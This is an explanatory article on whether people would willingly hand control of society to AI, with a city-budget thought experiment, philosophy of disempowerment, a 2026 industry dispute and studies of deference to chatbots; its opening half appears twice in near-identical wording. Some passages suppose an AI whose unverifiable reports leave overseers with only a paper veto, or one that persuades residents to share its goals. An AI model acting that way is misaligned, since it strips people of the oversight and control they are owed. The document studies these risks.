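# Whether humans would willingly hand control to AI, and what would make that acceptable

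## What it means to hand over control

Handing over control to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving AI systems the final say over matters that shape a society, such as what it taxes, whom it imprisons, and what it builds and where. A parliament could do this in a single vote. A society could also do it through thousands of small decisions by offices, firms and households, none of which looked like a change of government to the people who made it. Research on AI safety, which studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm, has mostly treated the loss of control as something that machines would force on people. But people might also give up the final say willingly, because they expect AI systems to decide better than ministers and managers do, or because keeping it takes time and money.

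People could willingly hand control to AI and be mistaken, so how they would behave is a separate question from whether they could be right, which belongs to moral and political philosophy. Both questions usually come up in connection with superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Both also usually presuppose alignment, a match between what an AI system aims at and what the people it serves intend or value, since few people would knowingly hand a country to a system that aimed at something else. But even fairly ordinary software could have the final say over something important if the people around it stopped checking it, so a handover does not require superintelligence.

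### Four ways to run a city budget

Control comes in degrees, and in more than one respect. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) distinguishes the direct control a driver has over a steering wheel from the indirect control of a passenger who tells a chauffeur where to go. He also calls control more robust when it holds in a wider range of circumstances, as when a skilled driver can still control the car in rain or when tired. He lists five aspects of control that a person can have or lack separately: whether the thing tracks the person's values, wishes or instructions; whether the person understands it; whether they can monitor it; whether they can intervene in what it does, and how often and precisely; and whether they can change or stop it. Someone who had all five fully, in all conditions, would have the most control possible.

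Delegation gives up only some control. A person who delegates lets another agent decide within limits that the person sets and can still change, as a mayor does with a finance director. The arrangement is revocable if the mayor can take the power back in practice and not only on paper. Delegation can gradually turn into handover, as the example of a city budget shows. Suppose a city has an elected council, a few dozen finance staff and about eight thousand budget lines, from bus subsidies to drains.

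At the lowest grade the AI only advises. It forecasts revenue and drafts options, and the council writes the budget.

At the next grade up, the AI decides and the council has a working veto. The system sets all eight thousand budget lines, which take effect unless councillors object. Councillors sometimes do object. In March, for example, they restore a library branch that the system had closed, and staff work out within a week how to fund it.

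Suppose fifteen years pass in the same city. The law has not changed, and the council can still strike out any line of the budget. But most of the finance staff have retired without successors, and the system now ties the bus subsidy to bond terms and to forecasts of school enrolment. Whenever a councillor proposes a change, the system reports that eleven other items will fall short, and nobody can tell whether that is true. The councillors still have a veto on paper, but they no longer understand enough to use it.

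At the highest grade of handover, nobody can overrule the AI, because the council has signed away its budget powers or the payment systems accept instructions only from the AI.

The paper veto leaves only some of Nyholm's five aspects of control in place. People still have the legal power to intervene and to stop the system, but they no longer understand it and have mostly stopped monitoring it. The match with people's wishes may be the only aspect fully intact, because the budget may suit residents better than any the old council passed. In the city with no veto, only that match could remain, and residents would have no way to restore it if the budget stopped suiting them.

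On this view, delegation becomes handover when the council still has a veto but can no longer use it in practice. The final say belongs to whoever prevails when the parties disagree, and councillors who cannot form a disagreement worth acting on never prevail. Councils already rely on people whose work they do not understand. Few councillors could check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, but the council can hire another engineer who can. Nyholm notes that different people may hold different aspects of control. So the council loses its veto in practice only when nobody it can call on, inside city hall or outside it, understands enough to say where the system went wrong. Robustness is a further complication, because a veto that works in an ordinary year may be useless in the week when a loan falls due, so a city could be at two different grades within a month.

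### Who loses what

A resident might live through all four grades and notice very little, because people use "control" to mean two things, and only one of them has to change. Personal agency is a person's ability to shape their own life through choices that make a difference. Collective control is the ability of humans to set and revise the direction of society together, through their institutions. In the city with no veto, a baker may have lower rates, better buses and more choice about where to open a second shop than she ever had under the council, even though she and her neighbours no longer have any collective say in how the city is run. Conversely, a council with full control of its budget can use it in ways that leave her very little choice about her own life.

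In this debate, disempowerment usually means that humans lose effective influence over their collective future, even if they survive and prosper. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. The first is domination, in which one party can get another to act as it otherwise would not and has no moral right to that power. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who has a great deal of power over the team but disempowers nobody, because the coach sets the training and assigns the positions with the players' consent and for their good. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the power to do things, above all to find food and shelter, form ties and build lives worth living. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A person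 can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, because people can keep their personal agency after humanity has lost collective control.

Political philosophers often use "domination" in a wider sense, to mean being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices at its own discretion, even if it never does. Bales acknowledges this sense but sets it aside to study domination that AI systems actively exercise. He does so because, on his assumptions, AI systems strong enough to seize power would almost certainly dominate people in the wider sense, which leaves little to investigate. The wider sense matters more when people hand over control willingly. A benevolent AI might never interfere in anyone's choices, and the disagreement would then be over whether its power to interfere is already a wrong.

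Bales also argues that if AI systems gain power, humans will not necessarily lose it. One party's gain is another's loss when the power is over others, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the power to do things can grow for everyone. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients. The standard prediction about AI concerns this second kind of power, the resources and abilities that help with almost any goal. Concluding from it that humans will lose power therefore uses "power" in two senses. The conclusion needs further premises, such as that AI systems will want human labour or fear human interference, or that their goals will extend far enough in time and scale to make control of civilisation worth having. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would need extremely strong AI empowerment, and that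 the case for expecting it is speculative.

Bales's conclusion is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and he assumes throughout that the systems have no concern for human flourishing. A handover changes both conditions. Because people give control away, disenfranchisement follows from the terms of the arrangement and no longer requires an overwhelmingly strong and ambitious machine. Whether people would also be incapacitated becomes an open question, and there is fairly good reason to hope they wouldn't be if the system really is aligned. Bales's reasons for thinking takeover improbable therefore don't show that a handover is improbable.

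It is not always clear whether people have given up influence or had it taken from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which incremental improvements in AI erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human labour and thought in these domains, voting and consumer choice steer them less. No one takes control by force in this account, and it is hard to identify when anyone agreed to give it up.

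Rule by the few people who own the AI is a different outcome, though it can look the same to residents. Suppose the firm behind the budget system can change the system's aims. The firm's executives then have the final say, and the AI is their tool. Bales treats this as a separate route to disempowerment, in which some humans use AI to disempower all the rest. It is not disenfranchisement in his sense, because even the whims of a single dictator would count as human influence over civilisation. To tell the two apart, a resident has to find out who can change the system's aims.

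Handover is different from extinction, and from succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of the future. Humans could lose control and still live long and well. Bales does see disenfranchisement and extinction as connected, because each can lead to the other. Extinction would end human decision-making, except through any plan that people had left for machines to carry out. A civilisation that humans no longer steer has lost one protection against extinction, which is that people who care whether humanity survives make many of its decisions. That protection matters most if the systems in charge do not care about human survival themselves.

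A loss of influence is much more serious if people cannot reverse it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. They allow that this could happen to people who are alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not meet this standard, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment needs to explain how these safeguards would fail.

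By that test, the city with the paper veto is in trouble but could still recover control. It could recruit accountants to run a shadow budget beside the official one for some years, until someone understood the budget again. Even the city with no veto may be able to recover, if a national parliament can give the council its powers back. Humanity as a whole has no parliament above it. The way back also has to be realistic. If it would take thirty years, or cut off the water supply while people relearned how to run the pumps, it is little more than a formality, like the paper veto.

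### Control of what, exactly

The discussion so far assumes that control is good and losing it is bad, which Nyholm thinks is too simple. He points out that self-control is a virtue, and perhaps good in itself, but that complete control over another person is wrong. He applies both ideas to machines. Control over an AI that is purely a tool is useful, and losing it is risky. If people can regard an AI as part of their own agency, controlling it resembles self-control and may be good for its own sake. But wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being is at the very least in poor taste, because it represents owning a person. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over AI is unambiguously good.

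This argument gives some reason to loosen control over some AI systems, but much less reason to hand control to them. It relies largely on symbolism and on AI's resemblance to people, so it applies less to a budget system, which has no face. Even if an AI did have the moral standing of a person, people could release it without giving it authority over everyone else.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers seldom define control when they warn of losing it. Most have meant control over the AI. Chin and colleagues argue that people care about getting the things they want, and that power over other things is only a means to that. A farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook, for example, will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. On this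 definition, people could keep control of food, friendship and public services without directly controlling the AI systems that help to provide them.

On this account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The means available must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, calls requisite variety. The aims of the parts must also fit the aims of the whole closely enough. Control in this sense exists at different levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so residents could lose control of the bus timetable but keep control of whether the city has decent transport. People can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and systems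 far below superintelligence can cause that much disruption.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control is very useful to defenders of handover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. It argues that letting such an AI decide could increase people's effective control of their situation, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. This sounds like a paradox under the ordinary meaning of control, but not under Chin and colleagues' definition, because residents who want clean water and safe streets and get them are achieving their goals, even if they could not begin to direct the system that provides them.

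It is less clear whether the residents set the goals, and if they don't, they lack control under this definition. Suppose that after a flood they decide that drains matter more than low rates, but the system keeps its old priorities. Any good outcomes they had before then did not show that they were in control. Or suppose that each year the council adopts goals that the system would have pursued anyway, so its decision makes no difference. The system might also persuade the residents to adopt its goals. Bales observes that AI systems which shaped human preferences would not strictly disenfranchise anybody, but would raise much the same worry. Sensing is also difficult, because if the only figures on punctuality come from the system that runs the buses, residents cannot tell whether they are getting what they asked for.

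Another problem with keeping the high-level goals and leaving the eight thousand budget lines to the machine is that residents often discover their priorities by arguing over individual lines. Few have a view on libraries versus buses until a library branch is about to close. The goals can still be separated from some details, such as pipe diameters, because nobody discovers their values by choosing them.

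## What it means to hand over control

Handing control to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving AI systems the final say over matters that shape a society, such as what to tax, whom to imprison, and what to build and where. A parliament could do this in a single vote, or it could happen through thousands of small decisions by offices, firms and households, none of which would look like a change of government to the people making it. Research on AI safety, which studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm, has mostly treated the loss of control as something that machines would force on people. But people might also give up the final say willingly, because they expect AI systems to decide better than ministers and managers do, or because keeping it takes time and money at every step.

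Whether people would willingly hand control to AI is a question about their behavior. The answer doesn't settle whether they could be right to do so, which is a question of moral and political philosophy, because people willingly do many things that are mistakes. Both questions usually come up in connection with superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. They also usually presuppose alignment, meaning that the AI's aims match what the people it serves intend or value, since few people would knowingly hand a country to a system that aimed at something else. But people could also hand control of something important to fairly ordinary software if they stopped checking its decisions.

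### Four ways to run a city budget

People can have more or less control over something, in several respects. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) distinguishes the direct control that a driver has over a steering wheel from the indirect control of a passenger who tells a chauffeur where to go. He also calls control more robust when it holds in a wider range of circumstances. A skilled driver's control is more robust than a poor driver's because it holds even in bad weather or when the driver is tired. Nyholm lists five aspects of control that a person can have or lack separately: the thing tracks the person's values, wishes or instructions; the person understands it; the person can monitor it; the person can intervene in what it does, with varying frequency and precision; and the person can change or stop it. Someone who had all five fully, in all conditions, would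 have as much control as anybody can have.

To delegate is to give up some control and keep the rest. A mayor who delegates to a finance director lets the director decide within limits that the mayor has set and can still change. The arrangement is revocable if the mayor can take the power back in practice and not only on paper. Delegation can gradually become handover, as the example of a city budget shows. Suppose a city has an elected council, a few dozen finance staff and about eight thousand budget lines, from bus subsidies to drains.

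At the lowest grade the AI only advises. It forecasts revenue and drafts options, and the council writes the budget.

One grade up, the AI decides and the council has a working veto. The system sets all eight thousand lines of the budget, which takes effect unless councillors object. They sometimes do. In March, for example, they restore a library branch that the system had closed, and staff work out how to fund it within a week.

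Suppose fifteen years pass in the same city. The law has not changed, and the council can still strike out any line of the budget. But most of the finance staff have retired and not been replaced, and the system now ties the bus subsidy to bond terms and forecasts of school enrolment. Whenever a councillor proposes a change, the system reports that eleven other items will fall short, and nobody in the building can tell whether that is true. The councillors' veto exists only on paper, because they no longer understand the budget well enough to use it.

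At the highest grade, nobody can overrule the AI. The council has signed away its budget powers, or the payment systems accept instructions only from the AI.

The paper veto preserves only some of Nyholm's five aspects of control. The powers to intervene and to stop the system still exist in law, but understanding is gone, and so is most of the monitoring. The match with people's wishes may be fully intact, because the budget may suit the residents better than any that the old council passed. In the city with no veto, only that match could remain, and residents would have no way to correct the budget if it stopped suiting them.

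On this view, delegation becomes handover when the council still has a veto on paper but can no longer use it effectively. Whoever prevails in a disagreement has the final say, and councillors who cannot form an objection worth acting on never prevail. Councils already rely on people whose work they do not understand. Few councillors could check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, but the council can hire another engineer who could. Nyholm himself remarks that different people may hold different aspects of control. The veto is therefore empty only if nobody the council can call on, inside city hall or outside it, understands enough to say where the system went wrong. Robustness is a further complication, because a veto that works in an ordinary year may be useless in the week when a loan falls due. A city could therefore be at two different grades within a month.

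### Who loses what

Control can mean personal agency or collective control. Personal agency is a person's ability to shape their own life through choices that make a difference. Collective control is the ability of humans together, through their institutions, to set and revise the direction of society. Only collective control need change across the four grades, so a resident might live through all of them and notice very little. In the city with no veto, a baker may have lower rates, better buses and more choice about where to open a second shop than she ever had under the council, even though she and her neighbours no longer decide anything about the city's spending. Conversely, a council with full control of its budget can use it to leave her very little choice in her own life.

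In this debate, disempowerment usually means that humans lose effective influence over their collective future, even if they survive and prosper. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. The first is domination, in which one party can get another to act as it otherwise would not and has no moral right to that power. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who has a great deal of power over the team but disempowers nobody, because the coach sets the training and assigns positions with the players' consent and for their good. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the power to do things, above all to find food and shelter, form ties and build lives worth living. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Because disenfranchisement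 concerns collective control rather than personal agency, a baker can lose her share in running her city and still keep her own life in good order.

Political philosophers often use "domination" in a wider sense, to mean being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices at its own discretion, even if it never does. Bales sets this sense aside to study domination that AI systems actively exercise, because on his assumptions AI systems strong enough to seize power would very probably dominate people in the wider sense, which leaves little to investigate. The wider sense matters more for a willing handover. A benevolent AI might never interfere in anyone's choices, and the disagreement would then be over whether its power to do so is already a wrong.

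Bales also argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. One party's gain is another's loss when the power is over others, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But many people can gain the power to do things at once. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients. The standard prediction about AI concerns this second kind of power, the resources and abilities that help with almost any goal. Inferring that humans will lose power therefore confuses two senses of the word, unless there are further premises, such as that AI systems will want human labour, fear human interference, or have goals so large and long-term that controlling civilisation would be worthwhile. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would need extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment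 is speculative.

Bales's conclusion is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and he assumes throughout that the systems have no concern for human flourishing. A handover changes both conditions. When people give control away, the terms of the arrangement disenfranchise them, even if the AI is not overwhelmingly powerful or ambitious. Whether they are also incapacitated is an open question, and the outlook is fairly hopeful if the system really is aligned. Bales's reasons for thinking takeover improbable are therefore not reasons to think handover improbable.

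People can lose influence without it being clearly taken or clearly given away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how incremental improvements in AI erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human labour and thought in these domains, voting and consumer choice have less effect on them. In this account, no one takes power by force, and it is hard to identify when anyone agreed to the change.

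Rule by the few people who own the AI is a different outcome, though it can look the same to residents. If the firm behind the budget system can adjust the system's aims, the firm's executives have the final say and the AI is their tool. Bales treats this as a separate route to disempowerment, in which some humans use AI to disempower the rest. It is not disenfranchisement in his sense, because even a single dictator's whims would count as human influence over civilisation. To tell whether she lives under an AI or under its owners, a resident has to find out who can change the system's aims.

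Handing over control is different from extinction and from succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of the future. A disempowered humanity might live long and well. Bales sees disenfranchisement and extinction as connected in both directions. Extinction would end human decision-making, except through any plan people had left for machines to carry out. Disenfranchisement would remove one protection against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives would no longer make many of civilisation's decisions. Losing that protection matters most if the systems in charge do not care whether humanity survives.

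The severity of a loss of influence depends heavily on whether people can reverse it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. They accept that this could happen to people who are alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not meet the test, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment needs to explain how these would fail.

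By that test, the city with the paper veto is in trouble but could recover. It could hire accountants and run a shadow budget beside the official one for some years, until someone understood the city's finances again. Even the city with no veto may be better off than it looks, if a national parliament can give the council its powers back. Humanity as a whole has no parliament above it. The way back also has to be realistic. If it would take thirty years, or cut off the water while people relearned how to run the pumps, it exists largely on paper, like the first city's veto.

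### Control of what, exactly

Nyholm thinks it is too simple to assume, as all this does, that control is good and losing it is bad. He points out that in human life self-control is a virtue and perhaps good in itself, whereas complete control over another person is wrong. He applies both ideas to machines. Control over an AI that is purely a tool is useful, and losing it is risky. If people can regard an AI as part of their own agency, controlling it resembles self-control and may be good for its own sake. But wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being is at the very least in poor taste, because it symbolises complete control over a person. What he calls the "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over AI is unambiguously good.

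This gives some reason to loosen control over some AI systems, but much less reason to hand control to them. The argument relies largely on resemblance and symbolism, so it applies less to something like a budget system, which doesn't look human. Even if an AI had the moral standing of a person, people could release it without giving it authority over everyone else.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise writers on the subject for seldom explaining what control is before warning of its loss. Most have meant control over the AI. Chin and colleagues argue that people care first about getting what they want, and that power over other things is a means to that end. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a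 foregone conclusion. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as a dependable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

Control, on this account, has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals. They must have a working loop for sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The means available to them must have "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. And the aims of the parts must fit the aims of the whole closely enough. Control also exists at different levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so residents could lose control of the bus timetable but keep control of whether the city has decent transport. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and systems far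 below superintelligence are capable of causing that.

The definition of control given by Chin and colleagues strongly favors the case for handover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. Letting it decide could therefore increase people's effective control of their situation, and refusing could be a grave mistake. This sounds paradoxical in the ordinary meaning of control, but it is consistent with Chin and colleagues' definition. Residents who want clean water and safe streets are achieving their goals if a system provides them, even if the residents could not begin to direct that system.

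It is less clear whether the residents are setting the goals. If they decide after a flood that drains matter more than low rates, and the system does not follow, they have no control over it, even though its outcomes have been good. They also lack control if the council each year adopts goals that the system would have pursued anyway, because adopting them changes nothing. The system might also persuade the residents to share its goals. Bales observes that AI systems which shaped human preferences would not strictly disenfranchise anybody, but would raise much the same worry. Sensing is also a difficulty, because if the only figures on punctuality come from the system that runs the buses, residents cannot tell whether they are getting what they asked for.

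Keeping the high-level goals and leaving the eight thousand budget lines to the machine is also harder than it sounds, because a city often discovers its priorities by arguing over individual lines. Few residents have a view on whether libraries matter more than buses until a library branch is about to close. Other lines, such as the choice of pipe diameters, don't raise such questions. People could probably hand over many decisions about how to reach their goals and remain in control, as long as they can change the goals and check the results. Councillors whose veto exists only on paper can't do either with any confidence.

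### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people in the AI industry fell out over handover, partly because they meant different things by the word. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who thought this way. He expected an AI to rule, hopefully a benevolent one, and told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

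In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) wrote that a common view inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anonymous sources familiar with internal discussions told her of a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The article does not specify how many employees held this view or what authority they had in mind. It also cites a slide, several years old, that came to light in litigation and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

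The rest of the report's evidence is on the record, and it is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he predicted AI systems that lead research projects and give humans orders, and described one possible future economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks makes sense to reward in humans. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

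Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea, open to the same objection as autocracy. He distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought automating tasks would save many lives, but he wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors and urged caution in trusting AI with alignment research. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some deployments that put people out of work, and expected people to go on doing some things simply because they like to.

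Amodei's rivals had also stated their positions, more briefly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Amodei retorted that executives who repeat such slogans do nothing different in their products. OpenAI then went somewhat further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people and declared that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Its reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so good alignment does not remove the worry about the paper veto.

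The two sides of the dispute over Anthropic were largely addressing different claims. Axios had reported a belief among staff that people will and often should give up some decisions, while Amodei denied that he himself favoured giving up government. Both can be true, and neither his post nor the spokesperson's reply settles what Anthropic's employees think. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, called the Axios report's framing uncharitable and said the denial fits Amodei's public statements as far as he knew them. He also noted that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, had disavowed the silent consensus. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reads Amodei's essays as inconsistent with the denial and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He also repeats an estimate by one writer, Teslo, that 30 to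 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. The record supports only the narrower claim that some people who build AI expect a handover, an unknown share of them would welcome it, and the heads of the companies say in public that they oppose it.

Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing is clear at the extremes, such as drafting a budget versus adopting one. The AI that distributes economic rewards in his 2024 sketch is harder to classify, and so is the system in the city where the veto exists only on paper. The city's system only performs tasks. It forecasts, drafts and checks the bond terms, and the councillors adopt the result each year by a show of hands. Nobody there voted to let an AI govern the city, and the firm that sold it these tools could sincerely say that it opposes handing government to machines.

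## How readily people defer to AI

Evidence can help answer how many people would behave like the councillors who adopt the system's budget every year. Economists have measured what people will pay to make a decision themselves, psychologists have tested how people treat advice from machines, and AI developers can see what people ask chatbots to decide for them. Nobody has run an experiment in which a society gives up control permanently, so the evidence from smaller choices needs some interpretation.

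### The price of keeping a decision

In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants often kept the right to make a decision even when they would have earned more by giving it away. They played a game in which one player begins with the right to choose for both and may pass that right to the other. Both players can put effort into finding out which option is best.

Having authority also changed how hard people worked. Players in charge worked harder than was worth their while, and many subordinates put in too little effort. Fehr (2010), lecturing on an earlier version of the paper, reported that a substantial minority of subordinates made no effort at all, although effort would have earned them money. If a city's finance staff react the same way, they will stop studying the budget soon after a system takes it over, years before any of them retires.

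People may keep a decision because they value control or because they expect the other person to decide badly. To separate these motives, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely they thought each outcome was, and used the answers to work out how someone who cared only about money would bet. That person would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control, which is roughly like choosing a bet on themselves worth about nine dollars over a bet on their partner worth ten.

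Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, first found the terms on which each participant was only just willing to delegate a decision. On those terms, the participant treated the gamble from keeping the decision and the gamble from delegating it as equally good. They then asked the same participant to value both gambles with no decision attached. Someone who now valued the gamble from delegating more highly must earlier have been willing to accept a worse gamble in order to decide. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide in this way, beyond anything it could get them.

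In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, people seemed willing to give up control for a fairly modest gain. If an AI's choices were worth 30 per cent more than a person's own, the average participant would presumably let it choose. But this extrapolates a long way from a quiz question. People might want far more in return for a decision about their children or their country, and an average hides the people who would refuse whatever the gain.

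*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people value control because they want independence from others, power or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. This suggests that people would also be reluctant to delegate to machines. A machine might suit someone who only wanted independence from other people, but someone who wants to be self-reliant loses as much by relying on software as by relying on a colleague.

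People's reluctance to hand over a decision may depend on whether it is already theirs. Fehr reported that loss-averse people, who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, were more inclined to hold on to authority. If loss aversion is the main reason people keep authority, they should fight harder to keep a power they have than to gain one they have never had. Residents who grew up with an AI-run budget, for example, might not feel they were missing anything.

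### Advice from machines

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes two contrasting findings from experiments on trust in algorithms before chatbots. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible, since a person could prefer the algorithm at first and stop using it after an error.

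Dietvorst and his co-authors then found an easy way around the aversion. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* summarises their finding that people were unwilling to use algorithms that far outperformed them unless they could have some small effect on the prediction. The size of the adjustment they could make mattered surprisingly little, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had. This is slightly worrying for a city, because a token veto might win acceptance for the budget system almost as well as a working one.

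Resistance was stronger for moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies with examples from driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred a human to decide, even when the machine's decision turned out well, apparently because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role or presenting it as more expert reduced the aversion somewhat but did not remove it. These studies predate chatbots that can discuss a moral problem at length, so the attitude may have softened since.

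More recent experiments on personal and moral advice from AI had mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted advice with a bad justification. People were therefore not following blindly, but they were relying on their ability to recognise a bad argument, and a system skilled at persuasion would avoid arguments they could recognise as bad.

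Shaw and Nave have the most detailed evidence that people sometimes don't evaluate an AI's answer at all. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately gives a tool a particular task, as with a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

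In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions each in a laboratory. The researchers gave 238 of them an optional chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. Participants with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

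A later experiment with 450 people online tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. Accuracy in the two experiments, in per cent, was as follows.

| Group | Without AI | With a correct AI | With a faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
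| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback made people much better at rejecting bad advice. They overrode the faulty chatbot 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment, but still followed it more often than not. The gap in performance between working alone and working with a faulty AI did not shrink, because paid participants also did much better when working alone.

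Shaw and Nave also ran an experiment with 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the same limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was faulty. People in a hurry with a correct AI therefore did far better than people working alone without a time limit, which helps to explain why a busy office would come to depend on a good system.

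The experiments don't fully support the word "surrender". Shaw and Nave use it for any case in which someone consults the chatbot and then gives its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2 per cent of the cases where the chatbot was wrong across all their studies. But a participant might have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The wrong answers were also tempting ones that people often give without help. Participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who repeated the chatbot's errors would have made them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect on those who opened the chat.

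Using the chatbot was not obviously foolish either. People with access to it got about 51 per cent of answers right, averaged across the questions where it was correct and those where it was faulty. That was slightly better than people managed alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If an AI were almost always right, deferring to it would be a very good policy for anyone who cared only about their score. A city council should worry more that people could not tell when deferring was leading them wrong. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, against 65.3 per cent for those without, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more faulty answers.

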